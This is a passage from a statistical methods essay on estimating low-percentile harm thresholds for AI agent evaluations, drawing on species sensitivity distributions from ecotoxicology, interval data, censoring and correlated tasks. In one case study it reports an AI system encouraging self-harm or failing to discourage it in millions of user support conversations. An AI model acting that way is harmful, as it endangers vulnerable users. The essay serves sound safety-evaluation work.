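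Noise can also raise the estimated percentile, making the tasks look safer than they are. Suppose 6% of tasks have a threshold of exactly 10 runs and the rest are far safer. With a standard error of 0.4, the estimates for the vulnerable tasks fall both above and below 10, and the fifth percentile of all the estimates is about 24 runs, compared with a true fifth percentile of 10.

Another objection is that the standard errors may be wrong. The corrected percentile for the ten tasks depends heavily on them:

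| Assumed standard error of each estimate | Corrected fifth percentile, runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 |
| 0.3 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 108 |

Overstating the error makes the system look too safe. Ignoring correlation between runs has the opposite effect, because the standard errors are then too small and the correction removes too little noise. Shared error adds nothing to the spread of the estimates, so the evaluator should leave it out of the subtraction. The evaluator can check the assumed standard errors by splitting the runs in half, as Jochmans and Weidner suggest, if the halves are independent.

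The subtraction can also leave a variance of zero or less. Software often replaces a negative result with zero, and the fifth percentile then equals the middle of the distribution, which would be 251 runs for the ten tasks. This can happen even when tasks differ considerably. If the true between-task variance were 0.16, the same as the error variance, about 12% of samples of ten tasks would give an estimate of zero or less. Such a result means the test was too noisy to measure the variation, so the evaluator should not report that all tasks are equally safe.

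A hierarchical model uses a range of values for the spread, which avoids a single estimate of zero but makes the result depend on the prior. In the GAIA example, Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation of task effects a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, which is highest at zero. The corrected spread of the ten tasks is 1.42 in the same units, and the probability of a larger value under this prior is less than 0.5%, although their beta-binomial model can absorb some extra variation elsewhere. A prior that works well for a mean can therefore make a low percentile look too safe when there are few tasks. Evaluators should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results.

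### More runs or more tasks?

For n tasks from a log-normal population, with equal errors, the standard error of the corrected percentile is approximately

√[V/n + 1.645² V² / (2τ²(n − 1))], with V = τ² + v.

The table compares ways to spend more on the ten-task test. The middle column uses the between-task variance from the example, and the last column assumes that tasks differ much less. The error variance starts at 0.16 in both columns.

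| Test | Standard error if τ² = 0.38 | Standard error if τ² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, current runs | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Ten tasks, twice the runs | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Twenty tasks, current runs per task | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Ten tasks, unlimited runs | 0.31 | 0.11 |

In the example, doubling the number of tasks helps more than unlimited runs on the original ten. When tasks differ little, doubling the runs helps slightly more than doubling the tasks, because noise makes up most of the observed variance. If a new task requires nothing beyond its runs, the two options help equally when the error variance is about 1.3 times the between-task variance. Below that ratio, doubling the tasks helps more.

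New tasks cost money because someone has to write them, set up the software and decide what counts as harm. If preparing a task costs about as much as all the example's runs on one task, the example's number of runs per task is close to the best choice. If preparation costs ten times as much as those runs, the best number is about 2.7 times higher. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single run on some agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars.

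The formula becomes unreliable when tasks produce fewer than one or two harmful outcomes each, so an evaluator cannot keep cutting runs per task to add more tasks. But the number of runs can vary by task. Seeing three harmful outcomes takes about 70 runs on task 1 and about 17,000 on task 10. The tasks that matter most for the fifth percentile also need the fewest runs to measure well, so an evaluator could give every task a short first round of runs and leave the safest ones with only a lower limit for their thresholds.

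## How are results known only as intervals carried through?

When results are known only as intervals, an evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest values the fifth-percentile threshold could take, or estimate the threshold by fitting a curve that makes the observed intervals as probable as possible. The right choice depends on whether the intervals summarise random error, give a range that surely contains the value, or set a limit on one side only.

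A confidence interval summarises random error. In the ten-task example, each log threshold has a standard error of 0.4, so its 95% interval extends 0.78 either way, which is a factor of about six in the number of runs. Values near the middle of the interval have more support than values near the ends, and about one interval in 20 does not contain the true value.

A sure range contains the value but gives no reason to prefer any point within it. For example, if a developer reports a harm rate as "2%", rounding means the measured rate was between 1.5% and 2.5%, which puts the threshold between 27 and 46 runs. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2007) define intervals this way in *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* and state that these are not confidence intervals, though they admit that a badly calibrated instrument can still give an interval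 that misses the value. A range can also express an evaluator's limited knowledge. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, give the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at 25% to 50% rather than exactly 40%.

Some results have a lower limit but no upper limit, such as the lower limit of 4.6 runs for a task with 20 harmless runs. Statisticians call these results *right-censored*.

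### Bounds from the ends of the intervals

The simplest method is to calculate the percentile twice, once from the lower ends of the intervals and once from the upper ends. For the ten tasks, the lower ends give 2.6 runs and the upper ends give 94, while the estimates themselves give 15.5.

These two values bound the population's fifth percentile if every interval contains its task's true threshold. No threshold is then below the lower end of its interval, so at most 5% of thresholds are below the fifth percentile of the lower ends, which makes that value a lower bound. By the same reasoning, the fifth percentile of the upper ends is an upper bound. The calculation also assumes that the lower ends and the upper ends each follow a log-normal distribution.

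Some curves fitted to values inside the ten intervals give percentiles outside these bounds. Lowering the seven lowest estimates to their lower ends and raising the other three to their upper ends gives a fitted percentile of 0.6 runs. Raising the lowest estimates and lowering the highest can give as much as 166 runs. This happens because raising the thresholds of the safest tasks also increases the standard deviation. These extreme selections no longer look log-normal, so a log-normal curve describes their tails badly. The lowest value avoids this problem because raising a threshold never lowers it. If all the intervals are correct, the lowest of the ten true thresholds is between 2.6 and 96 runs.

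If the errors are independent, the chance that ten 95% intervals all contain their true values is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Raising that chance to 95% requires intervals of about 99.5% each, which widens the bounds to 1.2 and 204 runs. But these bounds are too wide for random error alone, because they cover the case where all ten estimates are wrong by the full width in the same direction.

The method is better suited to an error that affects every task in the same way. Suppose a grader never flags harmless outputs but misses up to half of the harmful ones. Each threshold is then between about half and all of its estimate. The error changes all ten thresholds by the same factor, so the fifth percentile is between about 7.8 and 15.5 runs, before allowing for other errors.

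### Probability boxes

A *probability box*, or p-box, applies the same idea to the whole distribution. Instead of one curve for the share of tasks that have reached their thresholds, it has two:

lower bound at exposure x = share of tasks whose upper end is at or below x

upper bound at exposure x = share of tasks whose lower end is at or below x

At 100 runs, one of the ten upper ends and seven of the ten lower ends are below x, so between 10% and 70% of the tasks have reached their thresholds. The estimates alone give 30%. *Approximate Interval Method for Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2011) gives the formula with a weight for each interval, so an evaluator could count common tasks more heavily than rare ones.

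A p-box needs no assumption about where the values lie within their intervals, and can also describe a distribution when little is known about it. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) builds p-boxes from as little as a minimum and a maximum, and narrows them when the analyst also knows a mean, a median or some percentiles. If the distribution is fully known, the two curves coincide.

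*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) separates variability, which further study cannot reduce, from ignorance, which it can. In a p-box for AI tasks, the slope of the two bounding curves reflects variation between tasks, and the gap between the curves reflects ignorance about each task.

The box for ten tasks still describes only those ten. To make a claim about the population, the evaluator must also account for the random selection of tasks, for example by calculating a tolerance bound from the lower ends of the intervals. This reduces the 95% bound from 1.8 runs to 0.3, which provides almost no evidence of safety. If the intervals reflect only independent random errors, this adjustment is needlessly strict, because the original bound of 1.8 runs is already cautious.

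### Sampling values inside the intervals

A common alternative is to draw a random value from each interval, calculate the percentile and repeat this thousands of times. This produces a distribution of answers, but the analyst has to assume two things that the intervals don't specify, the distribution within each interval and how the draws for different tasks are related.

Most analysts draw the values independently. Ferson and Siegrist observe in *Verified computation with probabilities* that analysts usually assume independence for mathematical convenience rather than because they have evidence for it. A Sandia National Laboratories review of dependence in risk models discusses several myths about dependence and describes bounding methods for when it is only partly known.

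Drawing the ten tasks' values uniformly and independently from their intervals gives a fifth percentile between roughly 3 and 33 runs in 95% of repetitions. If one random shift moves all ten values together, the range is about 3 to 86 runs. The difference grows with the number of tasks because independent errors, unlike a shared error, partly cancel in the mean.

The independent draws give a middle estimate of about 10 runs, below the original 15.5. Correcting for random error raised the estimate to 24 runs, because the correction removes error from the observed spread. Sampling inside the confidence intervals adds error to that spread, so it moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

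### Fitting a curve to censored results

If the evaluator is willing to assume a shape for the distribution, maximum likelihood can use each interval directly. F(x) is the fitted share of tasks with thresholds up to x. A task whose threshold is between a lower end l and an upper end u contributes the probability of that interval, and a task with only a lower limit contributes the probability of exceeding it:

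interval: F(u) − F(l)

lower limit only: 1 − F(l)

The evaluator multiplies the contributions of all the tasks and chooses the mean and standard deviation that maximize the product. A task with an exact value contributes the height of the curve at that value.

Suppose the two safest of the ten tasks produced no harm in about 4,300 runs each, so the evaluator knows only that their thresholds exceed 1,000 runs. The table compares three ways to treat these two tasks. The first row shows the result when all ten thresholds are known.

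| Treatment of the two safest tasks | Mean of logarithms | Standard deviation | Fifth percentile, runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use their estimated thresholds | 2.40 | 0.697 | 17.9 |
| Fit them as "above 1,000" | 2.40 | 0.704 | 17.4 |
| Leave them out | 2.15 | 0.534 | 18.7 |
| Enter them as exactly 1,000 | 2.32 | 0.586 | 22.7 |

The censored fit almost recovers the original curve. Leaving out the tasks whose results are known only as intervals lowers both the mean and the standard deviation, and these two errors happen to cancel near the fifth percentile. Treating the limit as a measurement makes the tasks look more similar, and the system safer, than they are.

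The method is much less helpful when the censored task is one of the least safe. Suppose the evaluator had tested task 1 only 20 times and seen no harm, while the other nine estimates stayed the same. Task 1 would contribute the probability of a threshold above 4.6 runs, which is almost 1 on any plausible curve, so it would have almost no effect on the fit. The estimated fifth percentile would rise from 17.9 runs to about 35. A task with no observed harm may therefore be one of the safest, or it may have been tested too little.

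The limit of 4.6 runs is also less definite than the formula implies. If a task's threshold is n₅₀, the chance that n independent runs are all harmless is 0.5^(n/n₅₀). Twenty harmless runs have a 5% chance if the threshold is 4.6 runs, 50% if it is 20 and 87% if it is 100. But the censored likelihood rules out all thresholds below 4.6 runs and treats all those above it as equally compatible with the data. A hierarchical model that uses the harm counts directly avoids this simplification.

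Ferson and colleagues object to projecting when components that survived a test would have failed, because this goes beyond the data. A censored likelihood makes this projection through its assumed curve, while a p-box avoids it. Estimating a low percentile may not require the projection, because tasks whose intervals have no upper end don't affect the range for the lowest threshold if they are clearly the safest.

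### Why 95% intervals overcorrect

In their herbicide studies, Charles and colleagues entered 95% intervals into a censored likelihood. This corrects for measurement error, but by slightly too much. If an interval of width w is centred on the estimate x, its probability is

F(x + w/2) − F(x − w/2),

which is w times the probability density at x of a true threshold plus an error spread evenly over the width w. The fit therefore treats each estimate as if it contained a uniform error, whose variance is w²/12. When the intervals are narrow compared with the spread between tasks, the fitted variance falls by about this amount. Statisticians make the same adjustment, called Sheppard's correction, when they estimate a variance from grouped data.

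For a normal error with standard error SE, a 95% interval has width w = 3.92 SE, so w²/12 is 1.28 SE². The fit therefore removes about 28% more variance than the error contributed. With intervals of about 92%, it would remove the right amount.

The ten tasks have wide intervals, so the excess is larger. Maximum likelihood gives a fifth percentile of 17.9 runs from the estimates alone and 29 after subtracting the correct error variance. (The earlier figure of 24 runs used the sample variance, which divides by nine instead of ten.) Fitting the 95% intervals gives about 37. An evaluator who has standard errors should use them directly and keep the interval likelihood for ranges that are certain to contain the value.

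### Seven herbicide studies

The results of Charles and colleagues show how intervals and one-sided limits affect a fifth percentile. Each of their seven studies included two greenhouse tests on ten species. One test applied the herbicide to the soil and measured how many seedlings emerged, how many survived and how much their dried shoots weighed. The other sprayed growing plants and measured survival and shoot weight. Measuring these five effects on ten species in seven studies gave 350 sets of data.

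For each set, the researchers obtained a probability distribution for the rate that halved the effect. They then estimated the HR5, the rate hazardous to 5% of species, with a log-normal distribution and three different inputs:

- the median estimate for each species,
- the 95% interval for each species, and
- the same intervals, with some replaced by one-sided limits.

The replacement rule applies to 95% intervals that extend beyond the highest tested rate. The researchers calculated how much of the interval's probability was at or below that rate. If it was more than half, they kept the interval. Otherwise they recorded only that the species' threshold was above the smaller of two values, the lower end of the interval and the highest tested rate.

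An AI evaluator could use the same rule when testing at several exposures. Suppose the evaluator tests a task at up to 2,000 runs and estimates a threshold of about 3,200, with a 95% interval from 500 to 20,000. If the error is log-normal, about 30% of the probability inside the interval is below 2,000 runs. This is less than the cut-off of one half, so the evaluator would record "above 500". The cut-off is a convention, but Charles and colleagues reached almost the same conclusions with any value from 0.4 to 0.6.

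According to the paper's abstract, carrying the uncertainty through and including censored data both often lower the HR5 estimate, which would make it more cautious. The paper's results table supports this for censoring but not for the intervals alone.

| Input compared with median estimates | Comparable cases | HR5 lower | HR5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals | 34 | 10 | 24 |
| Intervals with one-sided limits, at least six distinct inputs | 21 | 18 | 3 |

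Most of the changes from intervals alone were small, and the median change was a rise of about 3%. But seven were rises of between 46% and 187%, while no fall exceeded 8%. The likelihood should produce rises, because it attributes part of the observed spread to measurement error. Some of the largest rises came from data sets that barely supported a fit.

Adding one-sided limits usually had the opposite effect: the HR5 was lower than with ordinary intervals in 19 of the 21 cases with enough distinct inputs. The limits mostly applied to tolerant species, whose thresholds could then lie far above the highest tested rate. This widens the fitted distribution and lowers its fifth percentile. Charles and colleagues also cite a simulation study by Green and colleagues, in which this treatment tended to underestimate the HR5, and more so when more values were censored.

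The exceptions show that the effect of censoring depends on which species are censored. In study 4, censoring raised the HR5 from 23 to 49 for seedling survival and from 12 to 25 for seedling shoot weight. Charles and colleagues found that when censoring raised the HR5, one-sided limits had often replaced values for sensitive species as well as tolerant ones. The same thing happened in the ten-task example when task 1 was censored.

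The researchers recommend at least six distinct intervals out of ten, including some with an upper end. This is a rule of thumb based on how well the curves fitted in their seven studies. Enough results must have upper ends because, with only lower limits, moving the curve to the right always improves the fit. The likelihood then has no finite maximum, and the software stops at an arbitrary value. In study 4, all ten results for seedling emergence were lower limits, with six distinct values, and the estimated HR5 jumped from 40 to 304,600.

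Test suites in which most tasks produce no harm could easily have this problem. If seven of ten tasks show no harm in 20 runs each, all seven have the same limit of 4.6 runs, so the suite has at most four distinct results. In such cases, Charles and colleagues recommend further experiments at higher rates. The AI equivalent is to do more runs of the tasks that showed no harm.

Even with enough distinct inputs, the estimate can be very imprecise. In study 2, five of the eight distinct inputs for seedling shoot weight were one-sided limits. The HR5 was 12, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 6,972. When the researchers used only the medians, the interval was 5.3 to 76. They advise readers to consider the wider interval as well as the estimate, but it comes from a bootstrap with ten species, so it may still be too narrow. They add that reducing each distribution to an interval discards information,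 and suggest further research on using the whole distribution. A hierarchical model can use the whole distribution.

### Two uses of intervals in AI evaluation

Zhang proposes an application of interval bounds to AI agents. The question is on what share of tasks a new tool or skill makes an agent worse. Zhang suggests calculating an interval for the change in success rate on every task, wide enough for all the intervals to be correct together with the chosen confidence. The evaluator then reports two shares:

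- *confidently degraded* tasks, where the whole interval shows a fall larger than a chosen margin, and
- *possibly degraded* tasks, where at least part of the interval does.

If all the intervals are correct, the true share among the tested tasks is between these two figures. The two figures are the edges of a p-box at one point. Zhang adds that for a wider population, the evaluator also needs a sampling design and an interval for the population's share.

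Counting the tasks on which an agent scored lower with a skill can badly overstate how many tasks the skill made worse. Zhang considers an agent that succeeds half the time on every task, with or without the skill. If the evaluator runs each version three times per task, the version with the skill will have fewer successes on about 34% of tasks by chance, although the skill made none of them worse. Testing more tasks makes this percentage more stable but does not bring it closer to zero.

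With three runs per version, the proposed intervals would avoid this mistake, but the evaluator would learn very little from them. Even if the agent succeeded in all three runs without the skill and failed in all three with it, the exact 95% intervals for the two success rates would be 29% to 100% and 0% to 71%. Because these intervals overlap, the evaluator could not call the task confidently degraded. Zhang found no study in the review that reported either share.

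The same approach can show how many tasks reach their harm thresholds by a given exposure. For 95% confidence that all ten intervals in the example are correct, each must extend about 1.12 in each direction on the logarithmic scale. With intervals this wide, we can't be confident that any task has reached its threshold by 100 runs, but eight of the ten may have.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, turn ranges into probability distributions instead. Their framework compares harm and exposure in two periods using public data, with exposure defined as the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. The analyst gives each quantity an estimate and an uncertainty factor u. The framework treats the quantity as log-normal, with the estimate as its median and 95% of the probability between the estimate divided by u and the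 estimate multiplied by u. The standard deviation of its natural logarithm is

σ = ln u / 1.96.

If an incident database has recorded a certain number of cases, the framework removes the part of the harm distribution below that number. This makes a difference only when the recorded number is close to the estimate.

Their case study concerns conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the framework gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" (exposure is growing while harm per conversation is falling), 9.8% to "escalating" (both are growing) and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

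These weights depend on drawing the four quantities independently. But Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the estimated number of conversations by the share of unsuitable responses. An error in the number of conversations therefore affects both harm and exposure, and cancels when one is divided by the other. If the uncertainty factor of 2 for harm already includes this error, drawing harm and exposure with this shared error raises the weight for "mitigating" to about 80%. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that stable errors cancel when the two periods are compared, but their independent draws do not reflect this.

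An evaluator could use the same formula to turn an expert's range for a task's threshold into a standard error. If the range extends a factor of six either way, the standard error is about 0.4 on the base-10 log scale, the same as in the ten-task example. The evaluator should subtract the resulting error variance only if the expert's errors vary independently from task to task, and not if the expert tends to be too optimistic about all of them.

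## What changes when tasks are correlated?

When tasks are correlated, the best estimate of the fifth-percentile threshold usually changes little, but its confidence bound can fall sharply. If the ten tasks in the example were five pairs of near-duplicates, the estimate would fall from 15.5 runs to about 13, while the 95% bound would fall from 1.8 runs to less than 0.2.

Two tasks are correlated if a low threshold on one makes a low threshold on the other more likely. In the simplest case, tasks fall into groups, and each task is correlated only with the others in its group. For example, if an evaluator writes ten tasks about deleting files and ten about sending emails, an agent that is careless with files will have low thresholds on most of the file tasks.

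Tasks can also be similar to varying degrees. Two tasks on the same database have more in common than two tasks on different databases, which in turn have more in common than a database task and a legal question. Likewise, closely related species share more of their physiology than distantly related ones.

In the third case, every task shares a component, such as the bias of a single grader. All pairs are then equally correlated.

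Correlation of scores across AI models is different from correlation between tasks within one model. Suppose every model's threshold is 100 times higher on one task than on another. The two thresholds are then perfectly correlated across models, but they are far apart for any one model, and each adds information about that model's distribution. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) separates the two kinds of correlation by modelling both the questions that several models share and the groups those questions belong to. Correlation across models makes comparisons between them more precise, because the difficulty of a shared question cancels, but only correlation within groups of questions affects how much we can learn about one model from a set of tasks.

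### How many independent tasks are 200 correlated ones worth?

Suppose n tasks come in groups of m, and the thresholds of two tasks from the same group have correlation ρ. This is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variation that tasks in a group have in common. Each task then covaries with m − 1 others, so the variance of the average log threshold is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where σ² is the variance between tasks. The factor in square brackets has the same form as the one for correlated runs of a single task. It is the *design effect*, which *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tasks that would carry as much information.

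For 200 tasks in 20 groups of ten with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 36. Adding tasks to the same groups hardly helps. With 2,000 tasks in those 20 groups, the effective sample size would be just under 40, and it cannot exceed 20/0.5 = 40 however many tasks are added.

Unequal group sizes reduce the effective number of tasks further. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a version of the formula that replaces m with the group size averaged over tasks instead of over groups. If one group has 105 tasks and the other 19 have five each, the average over groups is still ten, but the average over tasks is 57.5. The 200 tasks are then equivalent to about seven independent ones.

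These figures apply to the mean. For a percentile read directly from the data, the relevant correlation is between two yes-or-no outcomes, whether one task falls below the percentile and whether another does. The sample percentile is the value with 5% of the tested tasks below it. If 7% of the tested tasks lie below the true percentile, the sample percentile will be too low by roughly the extra 2% divided by the density of tasks at that point. The error in the percentile therefore comes from the error in this share, which is an average of yes-or-no outcomes. Woodruff used this idea in 1952 to calculate intervals for percentiles, and *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (Deng et al., 2018) applies it to grouped data from online services.

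If log thresholds are normal and ρ = 0.5, two tasks from the same group are both below the fifth percentile 1.22% of the time, compared with 0.25% for independent tasks. The correlation of the outcomes is (1.22 − 0.25)/(5 − 0.25), or 0.20. The same 200 tasks therefore have several effective sizes, depending on the quantity the evaluator wants:

| Quantity | Correlation that matters | Design effect | Effective number of tasks |
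|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of log thresholds | 0.50 | 5.5 | 36 |
| Variance of log thresholds | 0.25 | 3.3 | 62 |
| Fifth percentile of a fitted log-normal curve | both of the above | 4.2 | 48 |
| Fifth percentile read from the data | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71 |

The same ambiguity arises in biology. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) compares three definitions of effective sample size for related species, one based on the mean, one on regression and one on shared information.

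Correlation can also be stronger in the tail. If every task in 5% of the groups is vulnerable and no other task is, the yes-or-no outcomes within a group have a correlation of 1, even if the remaining thresholds are only weakly related. The 200 tasks then count as only 20 independent tasks, and there is a 36% chance that none of them is vulnerable.

The 59-task rule also gives less than 95% confidence when tasks are correlated. For 60 tasks in six groups of ten with ρ = 0.5, the confidence is about 82%. If the tasks within each group are identical, it is 26%.

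*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for a correction depends on how the sample was drawn. The design effect applies when an evaluator first picks 20 topics and then writes ten tasks on each. It does not apply merely because some tasks resemble others. An evaluator who draws 200 tasks one at a time from a large log of user requests has independent draws from that log, even if similar requests recur.

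ρ is also hard to estimate on the raw scale, because a few very high thresholds can dominate the estimate. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations* proposes calculating the correlation from ranks instead and using the result in the same formula. Taking logarithms of the thresholds removes much of the problem, but ranks are useful when some results give only a lower limit that is above all the other values.

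### Seventy-three species worth 38

*Correcting for Phylogenetic Autocorrelation in Species Sensitivity Distributions* (Moore, Priest and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on how correlation affects a fifth percentile. The researchers studied two pesticides, the weedkiller atrazine and the insecticide chlorpyrifos. The atrazine data covered 33 species of water plants, algae and cyanobacteria, and the chlorpyrifos data covered 73 aquatic species and 14 birds. They analysed ten data sets in all, including subsets such as fish and insects.

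For each data set, they built an evolutionary tree and measured the distance between every pair of species along its branches. They then calculated *Moran's I*, a measure of correlation borrowed from the analysis of maps:

I = n Σwᵢⱼ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) / [Σwᵢⱼ × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here yᵢ is the logarithm of the toxicity value for species i, ȳ is the mean, and the weight wᵢⱼ is one divided by the distance between species i and j. The index is positive when close relatives tend to lie on the same side of the mean. Moore and colleagues used it as ρ in a formula for the effective sample size:

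n_eff = n / [1 + 2r(1 − 1/n) − 2r²(1 − ρⁿ⁻¹)/n], with r = ρ/(1 − ρ)

For all aquatic species exposed to chlorpyrifos, the index I was 0.318 and the effective sample size was 38. A plausible cause of the correlation is that chlorpyrifos blocks an enzyme that algae lack, so algae tolerate it well, while crustaceans and insects are sensitive. The most tolerant species in the data could withstand about 148,000 times the concentration that affected the most sensitive. The index was statistically significant in four of the ten data sets, all of them for chlorpyrifos. Three other indices gave the same result on significance in every data set except the two for fish and insects.

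Moore and colleagues also built two small data sets from the chlorpyrifos results. For one, they deliberately chose 12 species whose sensitivities closely followed their evolutionary relationships.

| Data set | Species | Effective number | HC5, µg/L | Corrected HC5, µg/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrazine, all species | 33 | 29 | 28.5 | 28.4 |
| Atrazine, flowering plants | 9 | 14 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
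| Chlorpyrifos, all aquatic species | 73 | 38 | 0.0491 | 0.0475 |
| Chlorpyrifos, invertebrates | 41 | 23 | 0.0150 | 0.0142 |
| Chlorpyrifos, 12 selected species | 12 | 5.7 | 0.0515 | 0.0391 |

For the 12 selected species, a further correction for small-sample bias lowered the HC5 to 0.0269, a little over half the original value. Moore and colleagues recommend accounting for relationships between species as good practice, but conclude that the HC5 is robust to violations of independence.

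All five worked for Syngenta Crop Protection, which sells atrazine, or for the consultancy Intrinsik. A pesticide manufacturer would benefit from a finding that existing HC5s don't need to be lowered. But they published their formulas and results, so readers can check the conclusion.

### Why the estimate hardly moves

The correction leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by

n_eff(n − 1) / [n(n_eff − 1)].

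For 73 species with an effective size of 38, this factor is 1.013, which raises the standard deviation by 0.6%. The HC5 could therefore hardly have changed, whatever the toxicity data.

The factor is so small because the average correlation between species is low. If a is the average correlation over all pairs of species, the effective sample size for the mean is n/[1 + (n − 1)a], and substituting this into the factor reduces it to 1/(1 − a). An effective size of 38 out of 73 corresponds to an average correlation of only 1.3%, because most pairs are distant relatives. This weak correlation halves the effective sample size because each species is paired with 72 others, but it barely affects the spread.

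A confidence bound is more sensitive because it depends on how much information the sample contains. Moore and colleagues compared best estimates and did not calculate bounds. Approximate 95% bounds follow from using the corrected standard deviation and the factor k for the effective number of species or tasks:

| Data | Estimate before and after correction | 95% bound before and after correction |
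|---|---|---|
| 73 aquatic species, µg/L | 0.0491 → 0.0475 | 0.017 → 0.010 |
| 12 selected species, µg/L | 0.0515 → 0.0391 | 0.0018 → 0.00003 |
| Ten tasks, effective size 5, runs | 15.5 → 13 | 1.8 → 0.13 |

For the 12 selected species, the estimate falls by a quarter, but the bound falls by a factor of more than 50. The conclusion about robustness therefore holds for the best estimate in these data, but not for a limit meant to be safe with 95% confidence.

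The effective sizes may be wrong. When the index is negative, the formula gives more effective species than real ones. For the nine flowering plants, it gave 14 effective species and raised the HC5, although the negative index was well within the range of chance. An evaluator should not let a correction for correlation make a system look safer in this way.

Another problem is that the formula was designed for measurements in a line, such as readings on successive days, where each point has only a few close neighbours, so the effective size keeps growing in proportion to n. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator's properties may need further study.

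Species are related through a tree, and on a tree the effective size can stop growing. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, analysed traits that drift at random along the branches of an evolutionary tree. For estimating the value at the root, which is the mean in this model, 25 plant species were worth 5.5 independent ones and 49 mammal species only 6.1. Ané proves that the effective size cannot exceed

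kT/t,

where k is the number of branches leaving the root, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the distance from the root to the present-day species. The ratio t/T is the smallest correlation between species on the same main branch, so this is the same kind of limit as the number of groups divided by ρ.

If the 73 aquatic species carried only as much information as six independent ones, the corrected HC5 would be about 0.031 µg/L and the bound about 0.00003 µg/L. Ané's numbers come from other traits and other phylogenetic trees, so this only illustrates how much the result depends on the assumed form of the correlation. Ecotoxicologists rarely address this correlation. Hickey observes that scientists and risk assessors recognise that species are not interchangeable but typically disregard the fact.

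### An error that every task shares

An error that every task shares, such as a grader missing half of all harmful outcomes, doesn't change the spread of the results. It shifts each log threshold and the sample mean by the same amount, so the deviations from the mean, and therefore the variance, stay the same. Moran's I can't detect such an error either, for the same reason. If all pairs of tasks are equally close, the statistic equals −1/(n − 1) whatever the data.

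The estimated percentile, by contrast, moves by the full amount of the error. If the shared error could be a factor of two in either direction, the true value behind the estimate of 15.5 runs could be anywhere from 8 to 31, even before other uncertainty is included. The bound of 1.8 runs would have to fall to 0.9.

Adding more tasks does not remove this uncertainty. The table shows the standard error of the estimated percentile on the base-10 log scale, assuming the shared error has a 95% range of a factor of two in either direction.

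| Number of tasks | Without shared error | With shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The shared error adds little to the already large uncertainty when there are ten tasks, but it accounts for almost all of the uncertainty when there are 1,000. An evaluator who ignored it with 1,000 tasks would report an interval about four times too narrow. Spending a day checking the grader against experts would then improve the estimate more than adding another thousand tasks.

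Engineers face a similar problem with materials made in batches. *A User's Guide to RECIPE* (Vangel, 1994) describes a NIST program that calculates lower bounds for the strength of aircraft composites. For five specimens from a single batch, the program gave a 95% lower bound of 311 for the tenth percentile of strength. Its output included a warning that this bound assumed no variation between batches, which data from one batch cannot measure. With 31 specimens from six batches, the bound fell to 272 despite the larger sample, because the data now included variation between batches.

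A shared component can be part of what the evaluator wants to measure rather than an error. For example, if a version of an AI system is careless, all its thresholds are low. That carelessness adds uncertainty only when someone applies the result to the next version. The evaluator would then need to test several versions, just as Vangel needed several batches.

### Resampling whole groups

When the correlation comes from known groups of tasks, an evaluator can allow for it without a formula for ρ. The usual bootstrap draws single tasks at random, which treats them as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, instead draws whole groups, so tasks in the same group stay together in every resample. It also treats repeated answers to one question as a group, so 20 runs on each of ten tasks count as ten tasks rather than 200.

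Clustered standard errors also account for this correlation, but with a formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends them for tests that have several questions about one passage or the same question in many languages. The formula multiplies the deviations from the mean of each pair of tasks in the same group and adds these products to the ordinary variance. If tasks in a group always have the same score, each group counts as one observation, and if the scores are uncorrelated, the result is the ordinary standard error. In the ten-task example, pairing tasks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on raises the standard error of the mean logarithm from 0.23 to 0.31.

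Both methods need many groups. *GYROval* cites a guideline of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found that intervals based on clustered standard errors also failed in small simulated AI evaluations. They propose a Bayesian model instead, in which each group's success rate varies around an overall rate.

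Estimating a low percentile takes even more groups than estimating a mean. Like the ordinary bootstrap, the grouped bootstrap cannot produce a threshold below the lowest one observed. If all the vulnerable tasks are in one group, the result depends on how often the resamples include that group.

### Modelling the groups

In a model with *random group effects*, each group has its own deviation from the overall mean, and each task has a further deviation within its group. The variance across tasks is the sum of the two variances, and ρ is the share that comes from groups. The evaluator still has to assume both kinds of deviation are normal.

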